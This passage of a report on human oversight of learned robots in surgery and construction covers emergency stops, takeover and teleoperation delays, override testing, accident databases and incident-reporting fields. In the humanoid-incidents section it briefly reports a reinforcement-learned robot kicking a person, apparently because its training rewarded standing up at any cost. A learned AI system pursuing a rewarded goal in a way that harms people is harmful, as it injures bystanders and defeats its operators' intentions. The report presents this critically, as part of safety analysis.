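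5. If the supervisor doesn't answer, the system phones the site manager.
6. After ten minutes without an answer, the excavator shuts down its engine and stays locked until somebody has inspected the trench.

If a gas sensor goes off at any point, the excavator skips the waiting times, shuts down and sounds the evacuation alarm.

### Testing the pathway

Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, argues that testers should assess a robot's ability to detect its own uncertainty separately from its ability to learn from corrections. Kolhar tests humanoid robots at the company Figure AI but writes in a personal capacity. Separate tests make sense because a robot could call for help at the right moment and then learn the wrong lesson from the answer. He also recommends recording and reviewing every human intervention, since each may show where the policy is weak.

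An examiner could test the whole pathway by staging dangerous failures and checking whether the robot reaches its safe state before harm would occur. An alarm that comes too late should count as a miss. If the examiner stages 59 independent failures and the robot handles all of them in time, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of failures like those. The examiner should also leave some calls unanswered and time others to arrive while the supervisor is busy with another robot, because an untested fallback may not work.

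The examiner would have to repeat at least part of this after each update. Retraining changes how the policy moves the robot and what it computes from an image, so the old policy's successful runs no longer show how high the signal goes when the new version is working well. The maker needs new runs to calibrate the alarm, even if the new policy completes more tasks than the old one.

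## Experiments on stopping a robot and taking over from it

A person has to intervene when a robot calls for help or its supervisor notices a problem the robot has missed. An *emergency stop* halts the robot when someone presses a button. In a *protective stop*, the robot's own safety system halts it, for example when a scanner detects a worker, and the robot may continue once the worker has left. In a *correction*, a person changes what the robot is doing while it keeps working, for example by telling it to move left or pushing its arm. In a *takeover*, the person steers the robot or finishes the job by hand.

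Taking over an excavator requires more knowledge than stopping it with a red button, which almost anyone on a building site can do. The person taking over has to know where the bucket is, what the excavator was about to do and how to drive it.

### Stop categories and emergency stops

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. In category 0, the control system cuts power to the motors immediately. In category 1, the motors keep power while the machine brakes and lose it once the machine has stopped. In category 2, the power stays on after the machine has braked, so the motors can hold their position. The equipment maker Schneider Electric says the choice depends on the risk assessment and on what the machine does.

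A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops. The first edition (ISO, 1996) required the emergency stop to override all other functions in every operating mode, without hindering the release of trapped people. The next edition (ISO, 2006) defined it as a function that a person starts with a single action. Both rules remain in the current 2015 edition. The button stays engaged until someone resets it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine. A stop request that reached a learned robot only as another input to its policy would break the override rule, because the policy could fail to act on it.

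ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Both end with the power off, which is a problem for a robot that needs power to balance. A category 2 stop would keep it upright but isn't allowed, so the robot needs a category 1 stop in which it first kneels or sits down. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for these robots, is due around May 2028.

### When a plain stop is dangerous

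When the power fails on a robot that lifts façade panels with suction cups, the vacuum leaks away slowly, so the panel doesn't fall at once. If the vacuum can hold the panel for ten minutes and lowering it takes two, the crew has eight minutes to clear the walkway and start lowering. In surgery, an instrument may be holding a blood vessel closed when someone presses stop. If its grip loosens and the vessel bleeds 100 millilitres a minute, the patient loses half a litre in the five minutes it might take to prepare for open surgery.

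A standard therefore has to specify the safe state for each task, how quickly the robot must reach it and how long that state remains safe, rather than only requiring the robot to stop. The table gives four examples.

| Task | Effect of cutting the power | Safe state | What sets the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling into a ceiling | The bit stops | Bit still, arm brakes on | How fast a person could touch the bit |
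| Walking with a stack of boards | Robot and boards fall | Boards on the ground, robot kneeling | How long the robot can balance after the fault |
| Lifting a panel with suction cups | The panel hangs until the vacuum leaks away | Panel on the ground or bolted in place | The vacuum reserve |
| Holding a bleeding vessel closed | The grip may loosen | Grip maintained, other instruments still | How soon the surgeon can clip the vessel |

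### Distance and reaction time

When stopping is safe, engineers can calculate how far away a person has to be when the stop begins. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition of the standard:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance. K is the person's approach speed, which is 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. T is the time from detection until the machine stops. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the detector before it reacts, and Z covers effects such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

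If a person is walking towards a machine that takes 0.5 seconds to stop, K × T is 0.8 metres, and the two allowances are added to that. Engineers measuring T must use the longest of ten measurements, not the average.

The 2024 edition also covers machines that move. *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024), a summary by the British standards body BSI, lists this among the main changes. The formula now includes a term for the distance the machine travels before it stops. Suppose a site robot rolls at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. It travels 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres while braking, so the separation distance rises from 0.8 to 1.1 metres.

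These distances assume that a sensor triggers the stop. If a supervisor instead takes one second to notice the danger and press a button, T rises to 1.5 seconds. The person then walks 2.4 metres and the robot rolls 1.3 metres, so the distance is 3.7 metres instead of 1.1. The formula also doesn't cover every hazard. ISO (2024) excludes falling loads, so a worker under a panel needs another kind of protection.

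Distances are far shorter in surgery. An instrument moving at 20 millimetres per second travels 30 millimetres in 1.5 seconds. To stay within 2 millimetres, it could move no faster than about 1.3 millimetres per second. So near an artery, a stop button is unlikely to stop a wrong cut in time once the robot has started it, though it can prevent the next one or interrupt an error that builds up over several seconds. To prevent the first wrong cut, the robot has to slow down near the artery, or stop and ask before it cuts.

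### Surgeons, drivers and takeover times

Many designs for surgical robots assume that the surgeon will respond almost instantly. *STITCH* (2024) describes a suturing robot that relies on a surgeon who is "ready to take over at a moment's notice". The literature seems to contain no measurements of how quickly surgeons can take over from partly autonomous robots.

There is evidence that human intervention improves a surgical robot's results. *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (2022) cites an experiment in which the suturing robot STAR placed 94.74% of stitches accurately by itself and 98.1% with 25% human intervention. A surgeon who intervenes that much has little time to become bored, so the experiment doesn't show how well a surgeon would respond after an hour in which the robot needed no help.

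The closest experiment on takeover used a surgical console to control a simulated car. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 licensed drivers sat at the console of a da Vinci robot, which restricted their view, and took over from the car in an emergency. The researchers varied whether the car's alarm was true or false and whether another car was coming from the other lane. They measured the drivers' awareness partly by freezing the simulation and asking questions. The results are weak evidence about surgeons because the drivers were watching traffic rather than tissue, but a surgical test could copy the method by blanking the screen at the handover and asking which tube the robot was holding.

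A surgeon at a console may also have lost track of the rest of the room. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, the surgeon can't see the operating table, the patient or the team clearly, and collisions between the robot's arms, the assistant's arm and the patient are common. The bedside team may become less attentive when the surgeon controls more instruments. A takeover test therefore needs to include the whole team. *When the Robot Malfunctions*, an article from AORN, a US association of operating-room nurses, recommends that teams rehearse for a locked arm or a power failure.

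Research on cars provides better data on takeover times. Space Daily's *Over to you, automation* (2017) describes a simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton, in which 26 drivers took control back from an automated car in non-urgent situations. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers have to accommodate the whole range rather than the mean or median.

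The exact times do not apply to hospitals or building sites. The drivers had no reason to hurry, and a surgeon whose hands are already on the controls would probably be faster. Someone supervising 20 delivery robots might be slower, because they first have to work out which robot has called and what it is doing. Times would probably still vary widely between people in these settings. It makes little sense to use an average time for the person who triggers a machine's brakes if engineers have to use the slowest of ten measurements for the brakes themselves.

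### Remote control and signal delay

Operating a machine remotely is slower than operating it from the cab, even when the connection works well. Yamauchi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Leading to Reduced Construction Productivity in Unmanned Construction*, had four experienced operators who had never operated an excavator remotely drive a 12-tonne one, carry a 100-kilogram object and return. After two practice runs under each condition, they did five timed runs. With screens and a joystick, they took about 2.2 times as long on average as in the cab.

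The researchers changed one part of the setup at a time to find the cause. Three operators completed at least one run in the cab with a headset that showed camera images instead of the direct view, and their times rose by 33%, 43% and 94%. The controls also affected speed. With the same screens, one operator averaged 328 seconds using a copy of the normal seat and levers, but 497 seconds using the joystick. Losing the machine's vibration and tilt made little difference in this task.

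Four operators are too few for a precise estimate, but their inexperience makes the result more relevant to takeovers. If a learned excavator works well, its supervisor will rarely drive it and may have almost as little practice at remote control as these operators had. The supervisor should at least have the same levers as in the cab.

Delay makes this worse. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants steered a mobile robot along a route with delays of 0 to 500 milliseconds, and their performance first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. *Telesurgery of Microscopic Micromanipulator System “NeuRobot” in Neurosurgery* reports a similar pattern with a surgical micromanipulator, in a sample of only four. By the third session, the task took 60 seconds with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 66 seconds with 300, 82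 with 500 and 107 with 700.

In *Ultra Low Delay and Resilient Multi-channel Video Encoder for Efficient Remote Construction*, Nakajima, Hontama and colleagues adopt a target delay of 300 milliseconds for construction, based on earlier Japanese research in which shorter delays hardly affected work efficiency. They fitted an excavator with cameras and a new video encoder, which some of them had developed for their employer, and tested it on five kinds of wireless network. The delay from camera to screen was 115 to 163 milliseconds, or 213 to 261 when the system resent lost data.

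Those totals use the average network delay, but a person may need to intervene when the delay is longest. While the excavator was moving and turning, the delay on one radio link averaged 24 milliseconds but peaked at 402. Adding the 103 milliseconds for the rest of the system to that peak gives about half a second, well over the target. Efficiency is also a weaker criterion than safety. Even with a delay of 300 milliseconds, a bucket swinging at 2 metres per second moves 60 centimetres before the operator sees it move.

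Delays can be much longer with ordinary equipment. *Latency characterization in real-time robot supervision via network camera system* (Nguyen and Chosa, 2026) measured a total delay of 1.1 to 2.5 seconds for a small farm robot. Getting the image from the network camera to the computer accounted for 88.6% of the delay. If such a robot drives at 1 metre per second, it is 1.1 to 2.5 metres further along than the image shows.

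An experiment about building on the Moon is therefore relevant to sites on Earth. In *Exploratory study on time-delayed excavator teleoperation in virtual lunar construction simulation*, Seo, Gupta and Ham asked 36 people, most of them construction students, to load two rocks into a truck with a virtual excavator. Without delay, everyone finished within the ten-minute limit, in 225 seconds on average. When the excavator responded three seconds late, only 54% finished, and the average rose to 560 seconds. The average would have been higher without the ten-minute limit, which cut off the slowest attempts. Everyone did the session without delay first, so they had more practice when they faced the delay.

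People often adapt to delay by making a small movement, waiting to see the result and then making the next. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* describes early experiments on this "move and wait" strategy and gives a formula that adds the delay once for each movement. With half a second of delay, 30 movements take at least 15 seconds longer. Stopping the robot takes a single command, so it adds the delay only once.

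This is a good reason to give a remote supervisor a very reliable stop and leave the difficult movements to someone on site. The stop signal can have its own radio link because it needs little capacity. In Nakajima and colleagues' tests, all the control signals together used less than one kilobit per second, while each camera needed between one and three megabits per second.

### Long watches and lost practice

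A supervisor with a fast connection and familiar controls can still miss the problem. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, used this finding in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She also argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask those people to watch for rare faults, which people do poorly.

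Bainbridge also argued that manual skills decline without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when the automation fails. Taking over will be harder than ordinary work, since something has already gone wrong. The first generation of supervisors can rely on skills they learned by doing the job, but the next generation may never acquire them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely requires intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

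Suppose a surgeon does 100 gallbladder removals a year and a robot does the clipping in 95. The surgeon would clip by hand only five times, probably in the difficult cases. Surgical trainees would have even fewer chances to practise, and Robohub's *Beyond safety* notes that they still have to develop their skills largely through live operations.

Some medical evidence supports skill loss, though it does not come from robots. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence. That study covered 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in 648 colonoscopies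 done without the software.

The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the fall. The study also measured skill in noticing, not in handling instruments. But a surgeon who supervises a robot has to notice a wrong movement before taking over, so a similar loss would weaken the override even if the surgeon could still handle instruments as well as before.

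### Correcting a robot by voice or by hand

Correcting a robot keeps the person involved and interrupts the work less than taking over from it. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested spoken corrections on a two-armed robot that packed bags, prepared trail mix and cleaned plates. When the robot made a mistake, a person could give it an instruction such as "move a bit to the left". The corrections helped the robot complete more of its tasks, and training on them improved its later decisions.

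Those results measure whether the robot eventually succeeds, while safety depends on how soon it changes course. The gallbladder robot in *SRT-H* chose its next instruction every three seconds. If a surgeon's spoken correction had to wait for the next choice, an instrument moving at 20 millimetres per second could travel 60 millimetres first. Some policies also ignore much of their instructions, as the LIBERO simulations showed. Spoken commands are therefore a poor way to stop a robot, although they are useful for guiding it.

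Pushing the robot is a more direct way to correct it. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues had ten people push a robot arm as it carried a cup, either to keep the cup upright or to keep the arm closer to the table. People had to push less when the robot treated each push as information about what they wanted than when it returned to its old path. This method could suit a light care or rehabilitation robot, but an excavator is too heavy to push, and pushing an instrument inside a patient could tear tissue.

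Combining human and robot control may be no better than switching between them. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared the two in a virtual-reality study with a simulated telepresence robot, a screen on wheels that lets someone move around a distant building. In one condition, the robot blended the user's joystick commands with its own route. In the other, the user pressed a button to take full control. The outcomes were similar. An advantage of switching is that an investigator can establish who was in control at any moment.

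### Turning a stopping test into an override test

Published tests already measure how robots stop. ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), from a UK network on the regulation of farm robots, describes one that the University of Lincoln hosts. It covers robots with a footprint of less than two square metres and works as follows:

1. The robot first passes separate tests showing that it can detect objects and people.
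2. Testers mark out a straight path 10 to 20 metres long on firm, dry ground and record the light, temperature and surface.
3. The robot drives along it by itself, normally at 0.5 to 1 metre per second.
4. Testers put one obstacle in its way, such as a trolley, a box or a human-sized dummy. Moving obstacles cross at up to 1 metre per second and enter the path five seconds before the robot arrives.
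5. They measure the time from detection to the start of the stop, the braking time and the remaining gap.
6. They repeat each trial at least five times.

To pass, the robot has to detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials, react within 0.5 seconds of detecting it, leave a gap of at least 300 millimetres and avoid hitting anything.

The procedure is specific enough for another laboratory to repeat, but it is lenient in several ways. Five repeats without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, while the pass mark allows only 5%. Reaction time is measured from detection, so a robot that detects the dummy late can still meet the 0.5-second limit. Five seconds' notice at 1 metre per second is five metres, so the procedure doesn't test what happens when a worker steps out from behind a pallet.

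It also tests only protective stops. To test an override, the examiner would stage a fault that a person has to notice. A drilling robot might start towards a marked cable in a test slab, or a surgical robot might reach for the wrong tube in an excised organ. Timing should start when the fault begins. The examiner would record when the person notices, when they act, when the robot responds and when it reaches its safe state. For remote control, the measurement has to include delays in the camera and the machine. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) recommends measuring from the operator's command to the robot's movement, because the software's computing time leaves out much of the delay.

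The fault also has to come as a surprise, because an operator who has just been told to expect a failure will respond faster than one who has watched forty minutes of flawless drilling. Repeating the trial with the same person spoils the surprise and reveals little about how other operators would respond. It would be better to test 59 operators once each, since 59 trials without a failure would support a failure rate below 5%.

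### Safeguard or scapegoat

Critics argue that a human override often protects the company more than the public. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened.

In the best-known case, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

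The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake, which supports the case for overrides, but they also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers. Uber had relied on one person to stay alert through hours of driving with almost nothing to do, and Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why that would fail. The case applies well to a supervisor watching an excavator's camera feed alone, but less well to a surgeon, who has a patient on the table and a team in the room.

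Removing the override would not solve the problem, because then nobody could rescue the patient or stop the excavator. Patients also want somebody in charge. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all the participants expected their surgeon to be physically present and to intervene if necessary. But a hospital that promises this misleads its patients if stopping a cut takes 1.5 seconds and the surgeon has only half a second.

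An override is a real safeguard only if ordinary operators can use it in the time available, which testers can measure. The maker should be allowed to count the override in the risk assessment only for hazards where operators can do this. For other hazards, the maker has to slow the robot, add a safety function or take the task out of the operating domain. This would answer much of Elish's criticism, since a company could no longer rely on a person to do something its own tests showed to be unrealistic.

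A test could also lead to more unfair blame for operators. Even if all 59 operators in a test passed, almost one operator in 20 might still fail despite doing their best, yet a lawyer might use the result to argue that a sixtieth operator who failed must have been negligent. Investigators should therefore treat a missed takeover as a failure of the whole system unless they find evidence of negligence, such as a supervisor leaving their post.

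### Measurable requirements

Most of the following requirements need a number that depends on the robot and the task. A standard could require the maker to set that number before the trials and the examiner to check it:

- For each task, the maker states the safe state, the longest time the robot may take to reach it and how long it stays safe.
- A single action starts the stop, through a circuit that works even if the learned policy crashes. The examiner measures ten stops at full speed and full load and uses the slowest.
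- In a staged fault that they do not expect, 59 operators each bring the robot to its safe state before harm would occur.
- The robot's speed, multiplied by the slowest total time in those trials, is less than its distance from whatever it could injure. If not, the maker can't count the override as protection against that injury.
- With remote control, the examiner reports the longest delay as well as the average, with the machine moving. If the delay passes a set limit or the connection fails, the robot goes to its safe state by itself.
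- After a takeover, the policy sends no further movement commands until a person hands control back. The examiner counts any movement that the operator did not command, and the permitted number is zero.
- If the maker offers spoken or physical corrections, the examiner measures how often they change the movement as intended and how long this takes.
- Supervisors watch for no longer, and oversee no more robots, than the operators in the trials did.
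- Each supervisor does a minimum number of tasks by hand every month and repeats the surprise test every year.
- After an update that makes the robot faster or stronger, or changes how it hands over control, the examiner repeats the trials that the change affects.

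## Injury and malfunction records from hospitals and building sites

Accident records cover failures in ordinary use, rather than the staged faults that examiners use to test how people respond. Nearly all of these records concern robots that a person steers or that repeat a stored program, so they can't show how often a learned policy injures someone. They do reveal dangers that task tests miss, and they show how little information investigators usually have when they try to find out why a robot hurt a person.

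### Surgical robots

The FDA collects reports of suspected problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals have reporting duties, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software to find and sort the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, then checked its output by hand. The main robot of that period was the da Vinci, which the surgeon controls throughout the operation.

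A study of robotic surgery found 10,624 adverse event reports from a period in which US surgeons did about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The robot did not necessarily cause the deaths. Of the 86 deaths reported up to 2012, the reporters attributed 43 to the inherent risks of surgery, ten to the patient's history and six to mistakes by staff, and gave little or no explanation for the other 27. Malfunctions played a larger part in injuries than in deaths, and 254 of 410 injury reports (62%) described one.

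The table shows the main kinds of malfunction, and some reports appear in more than one row. A conversion is a switch to surgery without the robot.

| Malfunction | Reports | With injury | With death | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fall into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Instruments spark, or their covers burn or tear | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Instruments move or switch on unintentionally, or don't work | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
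| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Video fails or blurs | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

System errors, which the robot's own safety system detects before stopping the robot, led to conversion in 62% of reports and injury in 4%. Sparks and damaged covers led to conversion in under 2% and injury in 17%. Part of this difference may come from reporting, since a team may notice a torn cover only after it has burned someone. A hospital that counted only conversions would still overlook the malfunction that injured the most patients.

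A safe stop can also lead to an accident. In one report, an electronic part failed and the robot shut down with an error the team couldn't clear. The surgeon apparently worked the camera by hand instead of converting to another surgical method. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that holds the surgical space open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the accident to the failed part, poor training for such faults and possibly the surgeon's decision.

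None of the malfunction categories fits the typical error of a learned policy, in which the robot accurately performs a movement that is wrong for the patient. A hospital might record a wrong cut of this kind as a surgeon's mistake or not report it at all. Alemzadeh and colleagues note that events without a device fault are less likely to reach the database.

### What missing reports do to the numbers

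The FDA database contains malfunction reports for 0.46% of robotic operations, while studies from individual hospitals found malfunctions in 3% on average. If the hospital figure is right, only about 15% of malfunctions reach the database. If 30% were reported instead, the apparent malfunction rate would double without any change in the robots.

Reports about robotic surgery rose to about 1,000 per 100,000 operations in 2013, from an average of 550 between 2004 and 2011. Increased reporting may explain the rise, since the manufacturer had changed its reporting practices in 2012, and the FDA and the press had begun to question the safety of robotic surgery. Reported injuries and deaths per operation hardly changed.

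Later figures also depend on how completely events are reported. Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, counted 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, over an estimated 15.9 million operations. There were 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations. The combined rate is lower than the rate of about 83 that Alemzadeh and colleagues found for the earlier period, but less complete reporting could explain the drop just as well as safer robots could.

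Hsieh and Huang also found about 30 times as many reported injuries per operation with the da Vinci SP as with the X and Xi models. Surgeons may use the SP for different operations, or report its problems more often because it is newer, so the ratio doesn't establish that the SP is 30 times as dangerous. The ratio is still a good reason to follow every SP patient in a registry, the kind of study the researchers recommend.

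Some malfunction counts don't include the total number of operations, so they can't be used to calculate the chance of a failure in any one operation. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, classified 546 reported events from hip replacements, and 304 of them (55.7%) were hardware failures during surgery.

Automatic logs avoid much of this uncertainty because the robot records each operation whether or not anything goes wrong. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, describes an analysis of 1,835,192 operations worldwide in 2022 from the da Vinci manufacturer's database. The robot displayed at least one fault message in 2.45% of them. Surgical teams abandoned 0.07% of the operations and converted 0.05% to another surgical method.

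That is 70 abandoned operations per 100,000, compared with the 2.1 per 100,000 that Hsieh and Huang found in the FDA reports. The two analyses cover different years and models and may define an abandoned operation differently, but a 33-fold difference suggests that most such events never reach the FDA database. Logs are also incomplete, because they contain only what the machine can sense. A burn that a surgeon discovers two days later will not be in them unless somebody adds it.

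### Deaths at work

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths by searching descriptions of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "autonomous" and "driverless". Manufacturing accounted for 32 of them. The robot was fixed in place in 34 cases, and most of the robots appear to have been traditional industrial ones.

Even the number of deaths is uncertain. The official injury codes have no separate category for robots, and a keyword search misses any description that doesn't include the keyword. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency where Layne works, had earlier counted 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015. Their count was about 50% higher than Layne's, though it covered a shorter period.

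In at least 24 of Layne's 41 cases (58.5%), someone was doing maintenance on the robot. The true share may be higher because some descriptions were too short to tell. Seventeen of the 24 descriptions specify the work, and in 12 of those the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne gives no separate figure for set-up, but mentions Japanese and Swedish findings that many robot injuries happen during repair, testing, set-up and programming.

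A task test never covers cleaning and other upkeep. Learned robots may need people to come close for this more often than older robots do, because a policy that depends on camera images needs clean lenses. On a dusty site, somebody might have to wipe them several times a shift.

*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes a worker's death in 2015 at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. A driverless forklift had detected an obstruction, stopped and sounded an alarm. Investigators believe the worker went over and removed a piece of plastic stuck to the forks without first pressing the emergency stop. He was probably under the raised forks, outside the sensors' view. With the plastic gone, the forklift resumed automatically and the forks came down on him.

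The forklift had detected the problem, stopped and signalled for help, which are the first steps of an escalation pathway. But it had no rule requiring it to stay still until the person who responded had moved clear and restarted it. An examiner could test for this by placing a dummy under the forks, jamming the robot, removing the obstruction and checking that nothing moves. The same test would work for a drilling robot with a blocked bit or a delivery robot with a sheet caught in its wheels.

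### Injuries and construction records

Non-fatal injuries are more common, but the reports on them are less detailed. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that US employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while the 23 with mobile robots mostly caused fractures of the legs and feet. Hospitals buying delivery robots should therefore pay particular attention to how well the robots detect people's feet.

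Few of the recorded robot injuries come from construction. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, of which 15 came from construction and 12 from healthcare and social assistance. The healthcare claims cover staff, not patients. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators from 2009 to 2019, only 14 in services and construction combined.

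The Ohio construction claims cost $85,821 on average, the highest average of any sector. But half of them cost $634 or less, and five slips, trips and falls accounted for 99% of the money. The average therefore reflects a few bad falls around robots and provides almost no evidence about blows from robot arms.

Several cases involve the controls meant to keep people safe. A worker in Ohio reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and its wheel ran over his hand. Schoonover and colleagues report that a demolition robot operator in Washington State, who wore the remote control at his waist, bumped it against the machine, which moved and pinned him against a wall. A standard should require a stop that people can reach without entering the robot's path, and a portable stop button should not be able to start a movement.

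None of these studies gives separate figures for driverless excavators or mining trucks, so they cannot show whether such machines are safe. The demolition robots are the closest cases, and a person was steering each of the two that injured someone.

### Incidents with humanoids in 2025 and 2026

None of the records above documents an injury to a patient or building worker by a robot controlled by a learned policy. This is probably largely because few such robots are in use, but most of the records also have no place to note that a policy was learned.

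The most relevant recent incidents involve humanoid robots, mostly at demonstrations and in tests. They are hard to interpret because a humanoid that kicks somebody may be running a learned policy, replaying a stored routine or being operated remotely, and these can look the same on video.

OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the most serious injury. A Unitree robot performing martial arts at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. Her family and the museum's operator reached a settlement. The monitor's AI-generated summary describes the robot as "autonomous or semi-autonomous", which does not establish what controlled the kick. If it was a stored routine, the main failure was letting a child stand within reach.

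Other entries are similarly thin. According to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), a humanoid collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a robot that kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes a near miss in which a robot hanging from a crane thrashed about and brought the crane down close to technicians. Heise online's *Malfunction* describes a video in which engineers at an unidentified Chinese factory switched off a flailing robot before it hit anyone.

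One injury may well involve learned control. Futurism reports that a man tried to catch a falling Unitree G1, which kicked him in the nose as it struggled to get up. Eren Chen, who shared the footage in February 2026 and says he works for Booster Robotics, blamed reinforcement learning, a method that trains a policy by rewarding results. He wrote that the robot was trained to do whatever it takes to stand up. This explanation rests on a social media post, but if it is right, the policy did what its training rewarded, and the training did not sufficiently penalise hitting a person.

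Allegations in lawsuits need to be kept separate from accident counts. The blog Failure First reports on a whistleblower's suit claiming that Figure AI "gutted" a safety plan before showing its robot to investors. The claim is unproven and concerns how the company managed risk, but it could help a regulator decide which test results to request.

The forklift investigation established what the sensors could detect, what the alarm meant and why the machine restarted. Videos rarely show any of this. They are also a biased sample, because people share footage of a flailing humanoid robot much more readily than footage of a technician catching a finger in a gripper.

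### Why the records don't give rates

An injury rate is the number of injuries divided by the amount of use. Suppose 2,000 humanoid robots injure six people in a year. If each robot ran for 50 hours, the rate is about one injury per 17,000 hours. If each ran for 2,000 hours, it is about one per 670,000 hours, which is 40 times lower. News reports give the number of injuries but not the hours of use.

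The workplace studies have the same problem. Suresh and colleagues found that robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over 20 years, but they couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all firms. They suggest that better standards may have contributed to the fall, but a change in who worked near robots could have too. The 41 deaths in Layne's study were spread fairly evenly over 26 years, while companies were installing more and more robots. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell, but those data don't show by how much.

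The hours used to calculate an injury rate also have to match the type of accident. A delivery robot that drives through empty corridors all night accumulates safe hours without showing how it behaves around patients. Collision rates should therefore use hours with people within reach of the robot, and maintenance accident rates should use hours of maintenance. If maintenance took up 2% of the hours people spent around robots and accounted for 58.5% of the deaths, an hour of it would be about 69 times as deadly as an hour of other work. The 2% is an assumption, because the fatality records do not include working hours.

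### What a report should contain

In 55% of the Ohio claims, reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was behind a fence, and in 33% they couldn't tell whether its power was on. Suresh and colleagues recommend recording the robot's model number. That isn't enough for a learned robot, because two robots of the same model can run different policies. The following fields would let an investigator connect an accident to the tests discussed earlier.

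| Field | What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and software | Model, serial number, policy version and date of the last update | Whether other robots share the fault |
| Autonomy level | Learned policy, stored program, remote control, or a handover in progress | Who or what chose the movement |
| Activity | Normal work, set-up, cleaning, clearing a jam or repair | Whether a task test could have revealed the danger |
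| Conditions | Light, dust, camera position, patient or material, and people nearby | Whether the robot was outside its operating domain or its tested conditions |
| Alarm | Time, reason and recipient, or "none" | Whether the robot detected the problem in time |
| Override attempt | Who tried what, when, and how the robot responded | Whether a person could have prevented the harm |
| Outcome | Injury, damage or near miss, with a later medical update | How severe the failure was |
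| Use | Hours or operations with this version, and how many had people within reach | The rate |

The robot can fill in several fields in an injury or malfunction record automatically. Ando, in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, suggests that a policy should submit each action as a structured proposal, which a separate checker accepts, changes or rejects. The proposal would state the goal, the limits on speed and force, the system's confidence in its perception, and what to do if the check fails. An identifier would link the proposal to the model version, the site and the log. After an accident, an investigator could then distinguish a bad proposal from a good one that the robot carried out badly. Ando presents no experiment, so it is unclear how well this would work with a policy that produces many small movements a second.

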